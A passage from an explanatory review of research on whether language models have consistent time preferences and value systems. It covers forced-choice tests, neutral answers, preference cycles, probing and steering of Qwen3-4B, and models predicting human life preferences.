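According to *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), Shanahan and colleagues think a language model has no single identity and can produce a vast number of characters. If each character had its own discount curve, the model's answers would conflict whenever the prompt didn't specify which character should answer.

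Suppose half of a model's answers come from a character that discounts at 5 percent a year, and half from one that discounts at 60 percent. The model will then split evenly when offered 100 dollars now or any amount between 105 and 160 dollars in a year, even though each character is consistent. A model that answers at random within that range would produce the same percentages.

Asking two questions in one conversation would help distinguish the two-character model from the coin-tosser. With offers of 120 and 140 dollars, the two-character model takes both or neither, provided the same character answers throughout. The coin-tosser accepts exactly one offer half the time. Swapping the options in the second question would reveal a model that just repeats its first letter, but not one that repeats its first choice.

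In the role experiments described earlier, some models became more or less patient depending on their role. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found a related effect in a task about job applications. Five models compared cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as a long-term or a short-term orientation. The prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Both the role and asking the model to reason before answering affected ratings more for long-term orientation than for any of the other five values.

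These results show that context matters, but this explanation also requires a model to answer consistently within each role, which takes many repeated questions per role to establish. The cover letters also differed in tone, and a model could prefer a forward-looking letter without choosing to wait for money.

### Indifference and indecision

If a model has no preference between two options, a forced choice records whatever breaks the tie. Khan and colleagues tested this on another result from Mazeika and colleagues, who concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on the country. When GPT-4o rated pairs of countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, its answers also produced a ranking. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for 100 percent of the pairs.

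*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing between two values. They gave these neutral answers 48 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model.

Leaving out the neutral answers made the remaining ones more informative. The researchers compared each model's ranking of the values with the ranking implied by its forced choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When the largest Llama 3.1 model could give neutral answers about the values, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, which suggests that its forced answers had mixed firm preferences with nearly arbitrary ones. But when models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, many made so few definite choices that the correlation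 fell to around zero or below.

A neutral answer doesn't prove indifference, though. Developers may train models to treat nationalities equally when asked, and a model that answers "Depends" to almost everything may just be cautious. GPT-4o's forced ratings also formed a ranking, so it wasn't breaking ties at random.

Money questions are better suited to this test because there is little taboo against wanting money sooner. They can also separate indifference from indecision. A model with a discount curve should answer "no preference" only near one amount. If it is indifferent between 100 dollars now and 110 in a year, it should choose the later payment once that rises to 115. A model that still answered "no preference" at 115, 130 and 150 dollars would be undecided rather than indifferent.

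Malberg and colleagues used a seven-point scale with a neutral midpoint. Counting how often each model chose the midpoint in their existing data would be an easy first test for indifference.

### Completing a familiar text

Language models learn by predicting text, and their training data probably includes many questions about whether to take money now or later, from psychology questionnaires to finance exercises. A model might therefore have no time preference and just give the kind of answer that usually follows such a question. Its answers could be consistent for common amounts and delays, such as 100 dollars and one year, but inconsistent where the training text is sparse or contradictory.

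To test whether a discount curve fitted to dollar questions describes a general preference, a researcher could invent a currency, tell the model what it buys, and offer a choice between 83 units in five weeks and 97 in sixteen. If the curve predicted these choices much less accurately than it predicted answers to new dollar questions, it would describe only how the model responds to a familiar type of question.

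In Goli and Singh's experiments, GPT-4 discounted tokens more steeply than US dollars. The unfamiliar unit may have made the model less patient, but the steeper discounting might also have reflected doubt about what a token was worth.

If a model's answers stayed consistent with every new currency and delay, it would be hard to explain how completing a text differs from having a time preference, at least to someone who only wanted to predict the model's choices. The two might still lead to different choices if the prompt changed who was supposed to be answering.

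### The dispute over coherence

Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models have "coherent value systems" that emerge with scale. Their main evidence comes from forced choices among 500 outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic mug, receiving 5,000 dollars or physicists discovering a new particle. They looked for preference cycles, in which a model prefers the mug to the money, the money to the particle and the particle to the mug. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of such triples. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 percent.

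A utility function can be fitted to almost any set of choices, so Mazeika and colleagues checked, in the conference version of their paper, whether the fitted utilities predict comparisons left out of the fit. The utilities predicted 92.0 percent of GPT-4o's held-out choices but only 50.3 percent of random ones, so the good fit is not a statistical artifact. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found similar accuracy, 94.4 percent on average, for seven newer models on choices about religion, animals, countries and policy.

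Ajayi and colleagues object that coherent preferences should also extend to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from the original experiments and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write six variations of each, three less desirable than the original and three more desirable. They kept only the sets that another model, GPT-5.5, ranked in the intended order. Then they compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each.

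As an outcome improves, a model should choose it at least as often over the same alternative. On average, this held across all seven versions of an outcome in only 59.5 percent of cases, even though the models picked the more desirable of two versions 97.3 percent of the time when comparing them directly. A model's preferences could therefore form a cycle, in which it chooses A over B, an improved A over the original A, and B over the improved A.

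Both findings can be right, because the two experiments checked for cycles among different kinds of outcomes. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 usually differ a lot in value, so small errors rarely change their order. Neighboring versions of one outcome are close in value, and each set of seven has six neighboring pairs that a model could put in the wrong order. If these errors were independent, a pass rate of 59.5 percent would imply that about 8 percent of the pairs were reversed.

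A discount curve depends on comparisons between similar outcomes, so a model that reliably ranks very different outcomes can still produce an irregular curve. None of the sets that Ajayi and colleagues tested involved compound interest, so bad arithmetic can't explain all the inconsistency in forced choices.

The 59.5 percent average should be read with care, however, because win rates that never change also pass the test. A model that always chose the alternative would score 100 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 percent with reasoning on, but its average win rates were notably flat, and it had the lowest share of cases with a clear upward trend. The lowest score, 10.1 percent, may be partly because the researchers used that model's exact probabilities, where even a tiny dip counts as a failure. Without that model, the average is 62.8 percent.

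The two papers' findings on scale also differ. Mazeika and colleagues report a correlation of 0.756 between a model's MMLU score and how well utilities predict its choices. Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern in the GPT-5.4 family.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

*Share of cases in which a model never chose an improved version less often.*

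Three models from one family are weak evidence against a trend across 23 models. But the much less capable Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0 percent, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Capability may therefore improve the ranking of very different outcomes more than the ranking of similar ones. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

Models were less consistent on some subjects than others. With reasoning on, they passed 89 percent of the cases about life and species but only 39 percent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training data, which would fit either the familiar-text explanation or the several-preferences one. Another possibility is that the versions in some categories were closer in value to the alternatives, which makes reversals more likely.

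### Evidence from inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the source of temporal choices inside Qwen3-4B, the small model that failed their deadline test. They used patching and probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a particular property in a model's internal activity. Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, roughly the upper half of the network, with an attention component in layer 24 especially important. Probes were most accurate at layer 26, where they distinguished short-term from long-term cases 99.2 percent of the time.

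The researchers then tried to steer the model's choices by adding a vector to its activity as it ran. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of choosing it to 77 percent. Steering was less effective at layer 26, even though the probes worked best there, and stronger steering made the model's writing worse. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the evidence for steering "suggestive".

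The model's internal representations of time horizons form clusters ordered from seconds to centuries. Yet the same model often chose a payment that would miss the deadline. This can happen because representing a deadline is only one step in using it. The model must also compare the deadline with both payment dates, identify the earlier payment as the only one that arrives in time, find that payment's letter and output it. A probe can decode the deadline perfectly even if a later step doesn't use it or a bias toward one letter outweighs it. In the logit example above, the reward contributed 0.5 and the letter 3, so the letter usually determined the choice.

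The model may also lose some information about time horizons before it answers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the range of horizons turns into a two-way preference, short-term or long-term, where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. A two-way signal may be enough to distinguish next week from next century, but not to check whether a payment meets a specific deadline.

These results make it likely that the model's choices are related to time, but they don't show that it has a time preference. A model that only completed familiar text would also need to represent time horizons to complete it well. The layers aren't specific to time either, because probes on many of them could also detect how reliable a chain of reasoning had been.

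The steering vector may represent long-term language in general rather than patience, since it also shifted the model's open-ended writing from dealing with emergencies to planning strategy. Fitting a discount curve with and without steering would help distinguish the two. If the vector makes the model more patient, the model should require a smaller payment to wait, but still prefer larger payments to smaller ones. If the vector only promotes long-term language, the model may choose the later option however small the payment.

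Mazeika and colleagues also used probes to predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity. The probes were close to chance for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities for one with 70 billion. But such a probe might be detecting the model's knowledge of what people find desirable.

### Does predicting people count as a preference?

Language models can predict a good deal about what people want. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.4 and about 2,900 Americans pairs of life stories that varied in income, length of life and other features. They asked the people which life they would prefer for themselves and told the model to choose as a person would. Two people agreed about 61 percent of the time (a correlation of 0.22). The model agreed with a person about 66 percent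 of the time when it answered directly (0.33) and 68 percent when it reasoned first (0.36).

The model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by predicting the majority's choice. Suppose 71 percent of people choose the first story in a pair. Two people picked at random will agree 59 percent of the time, but a predictor that always names the majority's choice will agree with a random person 71 percent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's true preference in 86 to 92 percent of pairs. Giving it details about a respondent, including answers to questions about time preference, did not meaningfully improve its predictions, so it seems to predict the typical American's preferences better than those of any particular American.

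The experiment is better evidence that the model knows about human preferences than that it has its own, because the model was asked for a human choice. Abdel Haq and colleagues ask only whether the model's answers carry information about people's preferences, and do not claim that the model itself has any.

These results do count against a crude version of the familiar-text explanation. GPT-5.4 could not have memorized the survey's findings, because they were unpublished when it answered. Yet the values it put on the stories were close to people's, and when it answered directly, its trade-offs between income and longevity were within 50 percent of the human ones. If it was completing text, it was generalizing from what people write about their lives.

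Recent models are too patient to be imitating the typical person's choices about money, but they might be imitating financial advice, which tends to favor waiting for a good return. Comparing a model's default answers with the ones it gives as a financial adviser would help test this.

GPT-5.4's answers also show that a model can have both detailed knowledge and a strong position bias, so a large order effect is not evidence that its answers reflect nothing else. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as much as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. When it reasoned first, the effect was 1.7 times as large as in people, and in the same direction.

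### How stable are people's answers?

People don't give fully consistent answers either. When Abdel Haq and colleagues showed people the same pair of stories again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.49. GPT-5.4's correlation was 0.83 when it answered directly, or about 92 percent agreement. The comparison slightly favors the model, because it received an identical prompt in a fresh session, while the people had four weeks in which to change.

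People's answers about delayed money are also unstable. They changed over a year in the Danish experiment, and within a single session in the study by Enke and colleagues. Changes in people's circumstances may explain some of the instability over a year, but not the instability within a session.

People may not have a stable time preference to report and may instead use a rule of thumb, such as wanting about 50% more for any long wait. The experiment with shrinking payments described earlier supports this. If inconsistent answers were enough to show that a language model has no time preference, many people would have none either.

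For people, though, questionnaire answers can be compared with choices that have real consequences, such as saving, borrowing and putting off visits to the dentist. Measured discount rates predict such behavior only weakly. For a model, the equivalent would be choices it makes while working on a task, such as whether an agent accepts a quick, mediocre result or spends longer on a better one. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* makes this kind of comparison for preferences about religion, animals, countries and policy, and reports a "Utility-Behavior Gap". Similarly, a model whose answers fit a perfectly regular discount curve might not follow that curve when it has to wait for something during a task.
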